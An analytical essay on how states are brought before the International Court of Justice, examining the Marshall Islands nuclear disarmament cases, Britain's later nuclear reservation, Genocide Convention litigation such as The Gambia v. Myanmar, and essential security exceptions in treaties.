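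In July 2024 the Court held by 11 votes to 4 that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. The Assembly demanded withdrawal within a year, and Israel rejected both the opinion and the deadline. In April 2026, OCHA's *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026) still cited the 2004 and 2024 opinions when describing Israel's restrictions on Palestinian movement. Other governments reacted more than Israel did. Slovenia and Spain, for example, banned imports from Israeli settlements in 2025, although the war in Gaza probably influenced them more than the opinion did. Abbas (2026), in *Self-Determination and Judicial Silence*, argues that the Court has not sufficiently explained what duties its findings create for third states.

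The most recent of these opinions, in October 2025, dealt with Israel's duties towards UN bodies and other organisations working in the occupied territory. The Court said Israel had to allow and help UN relief work in Gaza, including that of UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees. It found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that Hamas had widely infiltrated UNRWA. Israel rejected the opinion, and in January 2026 it demolished buildings at UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem.

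This record should reassure a government that fears judges, because no objecting state had to change its conduct immediately. But it should also worry that government, because a state cannot protect itself from this procedure by refusing compulsory jurisdiction or writing careful reservations. The procedure depends on a majority in the Assembly, not on the state's consent.

### Nine applications on one day

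The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands under UN trusteeship. The Marshall Islands became a UN member in 1991 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. On 24 April 2014 it filed nine applications at the Court, accusing China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States of failing to negotiate disarmament.

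The Marshall Islands' *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2014) against the United Kingdom presents the treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate the weapons' elimination. The Marshall Islands said that its struggle against climate change, which also threatens its survival, had persuaded it that it could no longer accept disarmament as a distant prospect. It relied on the duty to negotiate that the Court had recognised in 1996 and did not ask the judges to decide again whether nuclear weapons are lawful.

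The Marshall Islands claimed that the United Kingdom had breached this duty by opposing negotiations on a ban and by modernising its arsenal to keep it indefinitely. It asked the Court to order the United Kingdom to comply within one year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself.

Of the nine states, only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had declarations in force accepting compulsory jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to consent to jurisdiction, and none did, so the Court never entered those cases in its list. Because India and Pakistan are not parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the claims against them had to rest on customary law.

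The Marshall Islands timed its suit with some care. It had deposited its own declaration on 24 April 2013, exactly a year before it sued, which was just long enough to satisfy Britain's twelve-month rule.

Britain raised five preliminary objections. It argued that it had no dispute with the Marshall Islands, that two reservations each excluded the case, that the Court could not proceed without the other nuclear-armed states, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Court upheld the first objection and did not consider the others.

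### The awareness test

The dispute must in principle exist on the day the applicant files. The judges confirmed that a state suing under the optional clause does not first have to negotiate, make a formal protest or announce that it will sue, unless one of the declarations requires it. But they said the evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant opposed its views.

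The Marshall Islands had never raised the matter with Britain directly, although British officials had visited the country. It relied mainly on two speeches. In one, at a UN meeting in September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament. The Court considered this an appeal for more effort, not an accusation that anyone had broken the law.

The second speech, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, was more direct. The Marshall Islands declared that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". Britain did not attend the conference, but the speech was available online. The Court said that the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and that the speech did not specify what Britain had done wrong. It concluded that Britain had no reason to respond, so its silence was not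 evidence of a dispute.

The Marshall Islands also pointed to votes in the General Assembly. In December 2013 it had voted for a resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, while Britain had voted against it. The judges replied that a resolution can contain many proposals, so a vote on the whole text does not show a government's view on each legal point.

Finally, the Marshall Islands argued that its application and Britain's response in court had made the disagreement obvious. The Court held that a lawsuit cannot create the dispute it is supposed to settle, because the respondent would have had no chance to react to the claim before being sued.

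The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016. The votes below come from its judgment in the case against the United Kingdom and from two case notes, Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* and a summary by McNair Chambers.

| Respondent | No dispute existed | The case cannot proceed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8–8, decided by the president | 9–7 |
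| India | 9–7 | 10–6 |
| Pakistan | 9–7 | 10–6 |

Ronny Abraham, the French president of the Court, cast the deciding vote in the British case. The vice-president, Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia, sided with India and Pakistan but not with Britain, and objected that the Court had treated the three cases as nearly identical. Peter Tomka of Slovakia believed that a dispute existed but that the Court could not decide it without the other nuclear-armed states. His position explains the difference between the two columns.

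### Criticism of the judgments

James Crawford, the Australian judge, wrote in dissent that the International Court of Justice had never before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed when the applicant filed it. He found no basis in earlier decisions for requiring awareness, and he would have allowed later evidence to confirm the dispute. Yusuf called the awareness test a "clear and undesirable" departure from precedent. Dalveer Bhandari of India, who was in the majority, agreed in his separate opinion that there was no dispute, but he thought the Court should have put less weight on awareness and ruled on the other objections too.

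The majority was reasonably concerned about surprise, since a government that first learns of an accusation from a court document has had no chance to correct or explain its conduct. But the Marshall Islands could have met the requirement with a single letter. In 1984 the Court excused a similar defect in Nicaragua's treaty claim, and it is hard to see why it did not apply the same reasoning to the Marshall Islands.

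The division among the judges also raised suspicions. The eight who voted for Britain came from France, the United Kingdom, China, the United States, Russia, India, Japan and Italy. Six of those countries have nuclear weapons and the other two rely on American protection. Only two of the eight on the other side, Tomka and Crawford, came from countries allied with a nuclear power. The legal scholar Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez concluded in *The International Law Gaze* that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The pattern counts against the fear that a world court will be biased against the great powers, though it does not prove that the judges voted for their governments, since they also gave legal reasons.

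The Court has since applied the test less strictly. In 2022 Myanmar argued that The Gambia could not sue it over the treatment of the Rohingya unless both governments had been aware that they held explicitly opposed positions. The Court disagreed and said a respondent could otherwise prevent a case by staying silent. It inferred a dispute partly from statements at the General Assembly and from Myanmar's failure to answer a diplomatic note The Gambia sent a month before suing.

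Applicants have also adapted by writing to states before suing them. South Africa sent Israel a note eight days before suing it over Gaza in December 2023, and Nicaragua wrote to Germany before filing its case. The 2016 judgments therefore offer little lasting protection to a state that wants to stay out of court.

### Britain's nuclear reservation

On 22 February 2017, less than five months after winning the Marshall Islands case, the British government replaced its declaration with immediate effect. The new text excludes any claim or dispute connected with nuclear weapons or nuclear disarmament, unless China, France, Russia and the United States have also consented to the Court's jurisdiction and are parties to the case. It also introduced the requirement of six months' notice.

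Parliament learned of the change the next day. In a written ministerial statement, *International Court of Justice*, Duncan (2017) linked it directly to the Marshall Islands' suit and said that Britain's actions on nuclear weapons and disarmament could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation". This is a serious argument about a duty to negotiate, because one state cannot conclude a disarmament treaty alone. It is weaker for a claim about any British use of a nuclear weapon, which the reservation also covers.

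Britain's declaration already excluded any dispute substantially the same as one previously submitted to the Court. Britain now added the word "claim". The addition may have mattered because the Court had just ruled that the Marshall Islands' first suit involved no dispute, so the old wording might not have excluded a second suit.

BASIC, a nuclear disarmament think tank, criticised the change in *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* (2017). It argued that the condition amounted to a complete exclusion because the other four nuclear powers were very unlikely to accept the Court's jurisdiction. BASIC also thought the change suggested that the government was not confident of winning on the substance.

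BASIC also wrote that the reservation would prevent any case at the Court over British nuclear weapons, even if Britain fired them. This is slightly overstated, because the reservation does not affect suits under compromissory clauses. A state could still invoke the Genocide Convention, for example, if it could argue that Britain had used nuclear weapons with the intent to destroy a protected group. The General Assembly could also request another advisory opinion.

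The British reservation resembles the American Vandenberg reservation, since both depend on other states taking part. But the British one excludes a subject, whatever the source of the law, so an opponent could not get around it by relying on customary law, as Nicaragua did with the American one.

India and Pakistan added national security exclusions in the same period, but it is unclear whether they were responding to the Marshall Islands. Still, although all three respondents had won, within three years of the judgments they had made it harder to sue them again.

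### Treaties that do not mention the Court

Britain had consented to the Court's jurisdiction through its declaration, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have to mention the Court. None of Britain's five objections relied on the treaty's lack of a clause on disputes.

The Court did not rule on the Marshall Islands' claims or on most of Britain's objections, so the case is not a precedent for enforcing an arms treaty through the Court. But it shows that leaving the Court out of a treaty does not prevent states from bringing disputes about the treaty there. To prevent that, negotiators would have to clearly assign disputes exclusively to another procedure. The case between Somalia and Kenya showed that the judges will not readily infer such an exclusion. Without one, each party with a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction has to protect itself with a reservation, as Britain eventually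 did, while the six nuclear-armed states without declarations needed neither an exclusion nor a reservation.

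## Armed conflicts brought to court under genocide and racial discrimination treaties

A government that has made no declaration under the optional clause can still be sued under a treaty it joined for other reasons. Since the 1990s, states have brought disputes over several wars to the Court under the Genocide Convention of 1948 and the convention against racial discrimination of 1965. Neither treaty regulates when a state may use force, and governments joined them mainly to condemn atrocities and racism.

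### Making a war fit the treaty

Article IX of the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's "interpretation, application or fulfilment", including disputes about "the responsibility of a State for genocide". Any party to the dispute can file at once, whereas Article 22 of the racial discrimination convention requires a state to try negotiation or the treaty's committee procedure first.

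A complaint that a neighbour has invaded, shelled a town and executed prisoners does not fit the jurisdiction clause of either the Genocide Convention or the racial discrimination convention. Under the Genocide Convention, the applicant has to show that the other state attacked a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in one of five listed ways, such as killing its members or preventing births, intending to destroy at least part of the group, or that it was complicit in such acts or failed to prevent or punish them. Under the racial discrimination convention, the applicant has to show that the other state treated people worse because of their race, descent, or national or ethnic origin.

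| Case and year filed | What the applicant argued | Main rulings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia v. Serbia (1993) | Serbia was responsible for genocide against Bosnian Muslims | 2007: Serbia did not commit genocide (13–2) but failed to prevent it at Srebrenica (12–3) |
| Georgia v. Russia (2008) | Russia helped to expel ethnic Georgians from two breakaway regions | 2011: no jurisdiction (10–6) |
| Ukraine v. Russia (2017) | Russia discriminated against Crimean Tatars and Ukrainians in Crimea, and financed terrorism | 2024: discrimination in schooling (13–2); other discrimination claims rejected (10–5) |
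| The Gambia v. Myanmar (2019) | Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya | 2022: The Gambia may sue (15–1); 2026: Myanmar committed genocide (9–6) |
| Ukraine v. Russia (2022) | Russia falsely accused Ukraine of genocide to justify invading it | 2022: Russia must suspend its operations (13–2); 2024: no jurisdiction over the invasion (12–4) |
| South Africa v. Israel (2023) | Israel is committing genocide in Gaza | 2024: interim orders, including one on the Rafah offensive (13–2) |
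| Nicaragua v. Germany (2024) | Germany helped Israel commit genocide and failed to prevent it | 2024: no interim order (15–1) |
| Sudan v. United Arab Emirates (2025) | The Emirates armed a militia that committed genocide in Darfur | 2025: no interim order (14–2); case removed from the list (9–7) |

### Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine

Bosnia sued Serbia and Montenegro during the Bosnian war and waited fourteen years for a judgment. According to the Court's press release, *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the Court found overwhelming evidence of mass killing across the country. But it found conclusive proof of intent to destroy the protected group only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men in July 1995. The other killings might have been war crimes or crimes against humanity, but Article IX of the Genocide Convention gave the Court no power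 to decide that.

The judges also held that Serbia had not directed the massacre, and that Bosnia had not proved Serbia knew its aid would be used for genocide. Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain forces it paid and equipped, although it could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk. A state can breach this duty without taking part in the killing, so the duty later appealed to countries that wanted to sue arms suppliers. Serbia did not have to pay compensation, because nobody had shown that its efforts would have stopped the massacre.

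Georgia filed its case on 12 August 2008, while Russian troops were on its territory. It had complained about Russian conduct in South Ossetia and Abkhazia for years, but the Court found that the earlier complaints were about peacekeeping and the use of force, not racial discrimination. It found that a dispute about discrimination had existed only since 9 August, and that in those three days Georgia had publicly accused Russia without offering to negotiate. Five dissenting judges thought this approach far too formal for a country under attack. The wording of the clause mattered because Article IX of the Genocide Convention would not have required negotiation.

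Ukraine took more care, exchanging notes and meeting with Russia for about two years before it sued in 2017, and the Court accepted jurisdiction. But the Court rejected most of the claims in January 2024. Ukraine had accused Russia of arming the separatists who shot down a Malaysian airliner in 2014, and the Court held that the treaty on financing terrorism covers money and other financial assets, not weapons. In Crimea, the Court found discrimination only in Russia's treatment of schooling in Ukrainian.

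In its second case against Russia, Ukraine used the Genocide Convention to contest Russia's claim that it was invading to stop a genocide in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine argued that there was no genocide and that a state abuses the treaty when it uses force on the basis of a false accusation. Within three weeks the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia did not comply.

In February 2024, the Court held that even a false accusation of genocide followed by an invasion would not in itself breach the Genocide Convention. Other rules forbid such an invasion, but Article IX gives the Court no jurisdiction over them. The Court kept only Ukraine's request for a finding that it had not committed genocide, by 13 votes to 3. In December 2025, the Court allowed Russia to add counterclaims accusing Ukraine of genocide, so the remaining case is entirely about Ukraine's conduct.

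A government concerned about treaty clauses could find this either reassuring or worrying. The judges eventually kept within the treaty, but for almost two years Russia was under an order to stop a war over which the Court turned out to have no jurisdiction.

### The Gambia's right to sue

In August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, and more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh. Bangladesh could not sue Myanmar because Myanmar could have invoked Bangladesh's own reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention.

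The Gambia, a small West African country with no direct connection to the violence there, sued Myanmar in November 2019 with support from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The Court unanimously issued an interim order in January 2020, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The order required Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence.

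In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue, and that Bangladesh, as the state most affected, should decide whether anyone did. The Court rejected this. It reasoned from its 1951 advisory opinion, which said that the parties to the Genocide Convention share a common interest in preventing genocide and have no individual interests in the matter. Each party therefore owes its duties to all the others, which makes them obligations *erga omnes partes*. The Court held that any party may sue over a breach of such obligations, whether or not it has suffered harm.

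The victims do not have to be nationals of the state that sues. Governments that commit genocide often target their own citizens, so a nationality rule would frequently leave no state able to bring a case. Bangladesh's reservation limited only its own right to sue.

Xue Hanqin, the Chinese judge, cast the only vote against. She did not accept that a common interest in a treaty gives each party the right to bring a case.

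Myanmar had warned that such a ruling would lead to a "proliferation of disputes". The warning was partly right. South Africa and Nicaragua have since sued over a war in which neither was fighting, but two cases are not many for a treaty with about 150 parties.

The Court based this right on the nature of the obligations, not on any special wording in Article IX. A disarmament treaty could create a similar common interest. If such a treaty had an ordinary compromissory clause, a distant country might be able to sue over a violation that the violator's neighbours preferred to handle quietly. Negotiators who wanted to avoid that would have to limit the clause to injured states.

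### Gaza and the suppliers of arms

South Africa relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, to which Israel has no reservation, when it sued Israel on 29 December 2023. It could not have used the racial discrimination convention in the same way, because Israel has a reservation to Article 22 of that treaty.

In January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts and to let aid into Gaza. It found that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible. It did not decide whether genocide itself was plausible, though many news reports said it had. That May it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, but the judges disagreed about whether the order covered the whole offensive or only any part that could bring about the physical destruction of Palestinians in Gaza as a group. Van den Berg reported for Reuters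 in September 2026 that the Court was not expected to hear the full case until late 2029.

Nicaragua's suit extends this kind of litigation to Germany, which is neither fighting in Gaza nor accused of killing anyone. The claims listed in *Nicaragua v. Germany* (Talmon, 2025) include contributing to genocide, failing to prevent it, and breaching the Geneva Conventions. Germany had argued since April 2024 that the Court lacked jurisdiction, but it gained time by waiting until the last permitted day, 21 October 2025, to file its preliminary objections.

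At the hearings in September 2026, Germany argued that Nicaragua had not taken the proper steps before suing and that much of the claim fell outside the Genocide Convention. Van den Berg reported that a ruling was expected by the end of the year, while Talmon had forecast the first half of 2027. Germany's amended declaration does not affect the case.

The Bosnian judgment helps Nicaragua by confirming that a state with influence over the killers can breach the duty to prevent genocide. But under the same judgment, a breach occurs only if genocide has taken place, so the judges might first have to decide whether Israel committed it. The *Monetary Gold* rule could prevent them from deciding this, because Israel is not a party to the case. A judgment in South Africa's case could remove that obstacle, but probably not for several years.

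### The judgment of 19 November 2026

The Court heard The Gambia's case in full in January 2026. The judges examined three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, according to *ICJ*, a summary by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar. Eleven other states intervened. Six of them, including Germany and the United Kingdom, had argued jointly that attacks on children can help prove intent to destroy a group.

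In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court held for the first time that a state had committed genocide. According to the online guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted an estimate that Myanmar's forces had killed at least 10,000 Rohingya and found that about 392 villages had been wholly or partly destroyed. The judges relied considerably on UN investigations for these facts.

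The Gambia alleged that Myanmar had committed four kinds of genocidal act and proved three: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births (deHahn, 2026, *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*). The Court did not find enough evidence for the fourth, that Myanmar's restrictions on food, movement and services were calculated to physically destroy the Rohingya.

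The vote was much closer on some findings than on others:

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| Myanmar committed genocide | 9–6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks | 9–6 |
| It failed to punish those responsible | 11–4 |
| It failed to pass the laws the convention requires | 14–1 |
| It did not directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide | 14–1 |

### How the judges inferred intent

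No document or order recorded a plan to destroy the Rohingya, so the Court had to infer the intent from what Myanmar did. As in earlier cases, it required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence.

The majority relied on four kinds of evidence. Myanmar had discriminated against the Rohingya for decades and spread propaganda that portrayed them as subhuman. Its forces burned Rohingya villages and left others nearby untouched. They raped women and killed children, which the majority regarded as attacks on the foundations of the group. They did this systematically and on a large scale, although deHahn reports that the dead made up about 1.2 percent of the Rohingya in the country.

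The Court then considered other explanations for the same conduct. Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents. The judges accepted that insurgents had attacked, but found that many features of the operations did not fit a counter-insurgency campaign. Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) reports that the Court also rejected the argument that a genocidal army would have killed everyone it could.

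In a joint opinion, the six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the violations. If soldiers kill some villagers to frighten the rest into leaving, the killing is a grave crime, but its purpose may be to empty the land rather than to destroy the group.

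Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that all the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An army can want both to drive a group out and to destroy part of it. The judges disagreed about whether an intent to displace, without any intent to destroy, could reasonably explain the evidence. The attacks on people who were already fleeing seem to favour the majority, because killing them was not necessary to make them leave. However, the attacks could still have been collective punishment, so they do not fully answer the dissent.

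### Cohen and Shany's criticism

Israeli law professors Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They doubt that blurring these categories will strengthen the Genocide Convention's protection.

The Bosnian case lends their criticism some support. In 2007 the Court distinguished genocide from ethnic cleansing, in which a state removes a group from an area. It also refused to infer genocidal intent from a long pattern of atrocities against Bosnian Muslims in many places. In 2026, however, a pattern of conduct was central to the majority's reasoning.

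The result differed from the Bosnia case more than the formal rules did. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic notes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited it to reconsider that standard. The evidence also differed between the cases. In Myanmar, unlike Bosnia, the state's own army carried out the operations, so The Gambia did not have to prove that a government had controlled forces other than its own.

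The distinction affects jurisdiction as well as the meaning of genocide. The Court has no general power over ethnic cleansing or war crimes, so if it infers genocidal intent more readily, Article IX will cover more wars. A government whose army has expelled large numbers of people from one ethnic group now has more reason to fear a suit than in 2007.

Justice in Conflict predicts that the ruling will considerably weaken Israel's defence, since Israel also says that it is fighting terrorists in self-defence. That prediction may be too confident. As Milanovic explains, most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power when soldiers killed or abused them, whereas most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting itself. The Court said that a killing can count as a genocidal act even if the law of war permits it. But whether an army obeyed that law may still help to show what it intended,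 so genocidal intent could be harder to infer in Gaza.

### What Myanmar has to do

The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate the crimes, punish those responsible where the evidence warrants it, and change its laws. Myanmar must also let displaced Rohingya return safely, give back or replace their property, and pay compensation where these steps are not enough. It has two years to report on the property it has restored and the compensation it proposes. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that the Court will set the amount of compensation in later proceedings.

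In 2022, Myanmar doubted that an uninjured state could claim reparation for people who were not its nationals. But The Gambia obtained these orders for the benefit of the Rohingya without having suffered any loss itself. The day after the ruling, a spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called it unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

### Reservations to Article IX

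A state can avoid all such cases by excluding Article IX when it joins the Genocide Convention. Sixteen of the treaty's roughly 150 parties have reservations that exclude Article IX or require their consent to each case. They are Algeria, Bahrain, Bangladesh, China, India, Malaysia, Montenegro, Morocco, the Philippines, Serbia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Argentina has a narrower reservation for disputes connected with certain territories.

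The Court has enforced reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which gives it jurisdiction over disputes under the treaty, even when the allegations were extremely serious. In 1999 it removed Yugoslavia's suits against Spain and the United States from its list. In 2006 it rejected the Democratic Republic of the Congo's argument that Rwanda's reservation defeated the treaty's purpose, holding that a reservation to Article IX affects only the Court's jurisdiction and does not change a state's duty not to commit genocide.

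Sudan faced the same obstacle in 2025. It accused the Emirates of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that had massacred Masalit people in Darfur, and argued that the Emirati reservation was too vague to exclude the Court. The Court rejected this argument and ended the case two months after Sudan filed it. Seven judges would have kept the case open for fuller argument, but the outcome should reassure a government that relies on a clear reservation.

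### Do these cases make states wary?

Critics of this litigation argue that it punishes states for joining humanitarian treaties. A government that accepted Article IX in the 1950s may have had another Holocaust in mind rather than a suit by a distant country over its arms exports. If a promise to prevent genocide can lead to an order to suspend a war, a cautious government might refuse every compromissory clause, even in treaties unrelated to war.

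The reply is that states should have foreseen from the text of the clauses that a case might involve an army. Article IX expressly mentions the responsibility of states for genocide, and genocide often takes place during a war. The Court also enforced the limits of the text against Georgia, Sudan and, in the end, Ukraine. This reply is strongest for the accusation against Myanmar, which is exactly what Article IX describes. It is weaker as a defence of the right of any party to sue, which the Court derived from the treaty's purpose, and of interim orders made before the judges have settled their jurisdiction.

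Governments' behaviour so far gives the critics little support. No party has left the Genocide Convention, and about a dozen states, most of them from the former Soviet bloc, withdrew their reservations to Article IX between 1989 and 2009. Ukraine could sue Russia under the convention only because Russia had withdrawn its reservation. Rwanda and Spain also withdrew theirs within about ten years of using them to win cases.

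A state already bound by a treaty cannot easily react to an unwelcome judgment. It generally cannot add a reservation after joining, and the Genocide Convention allows withdrawal only at five-year intervals. A state that wanted to leave because of the Myanmar ruling would have to wait until January 2031. The lack of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that states are not worried.

New treaties are a better test of the critics' argument, but few of them still gave the Court compulsory jurisdiction by the time most of these cases began, so the cases cannot have caused that decline. In 2028 and 2029, governments are due to negotiate a convention on crimes against humanity, which would cover many of the atrocities that the judges could not rule on in Bosnia. The draft would let one state take another to the Court but allow states to opt out. The critics will have a much stronger case if governments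 that accepted Article IX without a reservation insist on removing the draft's clause on the Court, or opt out of it in large numbers.

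## Whether an essential security exception keeps judges out

A government that fears being sued under a treaty can still accept the Court's jurisdiction through a compromissory clause and add an essential security exception. The exception permits measures needed to protect a party's essential security interests, even if the treaty would otherwise forbid them. Such exceptions are common in commercial treaties, and the Court has dealt with them or similar clauses in five cases.

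### Two wordings

Some exceptions cover measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. Others cover measures that the party "considers necessary" for that purpose, which makes these exceptions at least partly self-judging.

Suppose Arcadia has promised to keep its ports open to Ruritanian ships. It then closes one port, saying Ruritanian crews have been photographing a nearby naval base, and Ruritania sues.

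| | "Necessary to protect" | "Considers necessary" |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the closure was necessary? | The court | Arcadia |
| What can the court review? | Whether Arcadia faced a real risk, and whether it needed to close the port to meet it | Whether Arcadia acted in good faith, and whether its reasons are of a kind the clause allows |
| How could Arcadia lose? | A ban on cameras would have been enough | Its real aim was to protect a local shipping company |
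| Can the court hear the case? | Yes | Usually, unless the treaty clearly says otherwise |

### The 1956 treaty with Nicaragua

The Court first interpreted an essential security exception in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The two countries' 1956 friendship treaty did not bar measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In 1986 the Court contrasted this wording with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, whose security exception covers action that a party "considers necessary". Because the 1956 treaty lacked those words, the judges could decide whether the American measures were necessary.

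The Court accepted that essential security interests extend beyond protection from armed attack, but the risk to them had to be reasonable, and the measures had to be necessary, not merely useful. The mining of Nicaragua's ports failed this test. So did the trade embargo that President Reagan declared in May 1985 after finding that Nicaragua threatened American national security. The United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and the Court found no evidence showing how those policies had become a threat to essential security interests by then.

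If the United States had met the test for the essential security exception, it would have had a complete defence to Nicaragua's claims under the treaty. The ICJ reasoned in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* that a state cannot defeat a treaty's purpose by doing something the treaty expressly permits. But the exception could not have protected the United States from Nicaragua's separate claims under customary law.

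### The Iranian oil platforms

During the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral ships suffered heavy damage. The United States put eleven Kuwaiti ships under its flag and escorted them. On 16 October 1987, a missile hit one of them, the *Sea Isle City*, near Kuwait. Three days later, American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988, after a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts*, American forces attacked two more groups of platforms.

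Iran sued under its 1955 treaty with the United States, which guaranteed "freedom of commerce and navigation" between their territories. The treaty's security exception was almost identical to the one in the Nicaraguan treaty. In 1996 the Court held that the exception offered only a possible defence on the merits and did not limit its jurisdiction.

The United States argued that the judges should test its attacks only against the words of the exception, which it said could cover more than lawful self-defence. It also asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what its security required. The ICJ (2003) rejected the first argument, holding that the parties to a treaty of friendship could not have meant to permit unlawful force against each other, and that judges must interpret a treaty in light of other relevant law. The exception could therefore cover American force only if it was lawful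 self-defence. The requirement that self-defence be necessary is "strict and objective", so the Court did not need to decide how much discretion a state has over other measures.

The United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it, and the Court found the evidence insufficient. Sailors had found mines near the damaged warship whose serial numbers matched those on Iranian mines, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The Court also said that the American attacks would have been unlawful even if Iran had been responsible for the missile and the mine. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but, as far as the evidence showed, never about military activity on the platforms. The attacks of April 1988 were also part of an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, a disproportionate response to a mine that had damaged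 one warship without sinking it or killing anyone.

Iran still lost, because the Court found that the attacks had not infringed the freedom that the treaty protected. The first platforms the Americans struck were under repair after Iraqi attacks and producing no oil. By the time of the second attacks, an American embargo had stopped direct imports of Iranian crude. Iran argued that its oil still reached the United States through European refineries, but the Court held that this was trade with the companies in between, not trade between Iran and the United States.

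The claim failed for lack of trade, so the judges could have dismissed it without ruling on the use of force. The Court decided to examine the exception first, in paragraphs that Ochoa Ruiz and Salamanca (2018) describe as "controversial". It explained that the dispute had been about the use of force from the start, and that both governments considered the issue important.

The vote makes agreement on the exception look wider than it was. The finding that the exception did not apply passed by 14 votes to 2, according to the International Court of Justice's press release *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003). But the same paragraph of the judgment also rejected Iran's claim, so the judges could not vote on the two findings separately. One judge voted in favour but, in an opinion published by the Court, disagreed with the finding on the exception. Rosalyn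 Higgins, the British judge, also voted in favour but objected that the Court had replaced the words of the exception with the general law on the use of force.

A cautious government has reason to worry about this judgment. The 1955 treaty contained no rules on self-defence, but the judges applied such rules because the United States invoked the exception in its defence. The United States could have avoided some of this by relying only on the absence of trade, but giving up its main defence would have been a large risk.

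### France's refusal to hand over a file

The Court dealt with a self-judging clause in a case between Djibouti and France. Bernard Borrel, a French judge, died in Djibouti in 1995. In November 2004 Djibouti used a 1986 convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters to ask France for the file of the French investigation into his death. The convention let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

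The French investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused to give Djibouti the file because it contained intelligence documents that ministries had declassified for the investigation. Djibouti accepted that France had wide discretion but argued that France had to use it reasonably and in good faith.

In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the ICJ agreed that the clause gave France "very considerable discretion", subject to good faith. The Court checked whether Clément, the French investigating judge, had authority under French law to decide and whether the reasons given were of a kind the convention allowed. It noted that Clément had not made clear why France could not send part of the file with the secret material removed. That question might have decided the case if the clause had required the refusal to be "necessary", but the Court accepted the refusal.

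France lost on a narrower point. Another article of the convention required a state to give reasons for refusing, and France's ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". The Court held that even citing the exception without explanation would not have been enough, because a short explanation helps a state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request. The loss had little consequence for France, since the finding of a breach was the only remedy, according to the ICJ's press release, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008).

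The review was light, but a government that gave no reasons, or reasons unrelated to the listed interests, could still have lost. A government that used a plausible security reason to hide another motive would be much harder to catch, because an opponent would need evidence of what its officials really intended.

### Frozen assets and renewed sanctions

Iran sued the United States under the 1955 treaty again in 2016. The United States had let victims of terrorism sue states it listed as sponsors of terrorism, and American courts had ordered Iran to pay victims large sums. In 2012 an executive order blocked the assets of the Iranian government and Iranian financial institutions, including the central bank, Bank Markazi. Iran argued that these measures violated the treaty's protections for companies and commerce.

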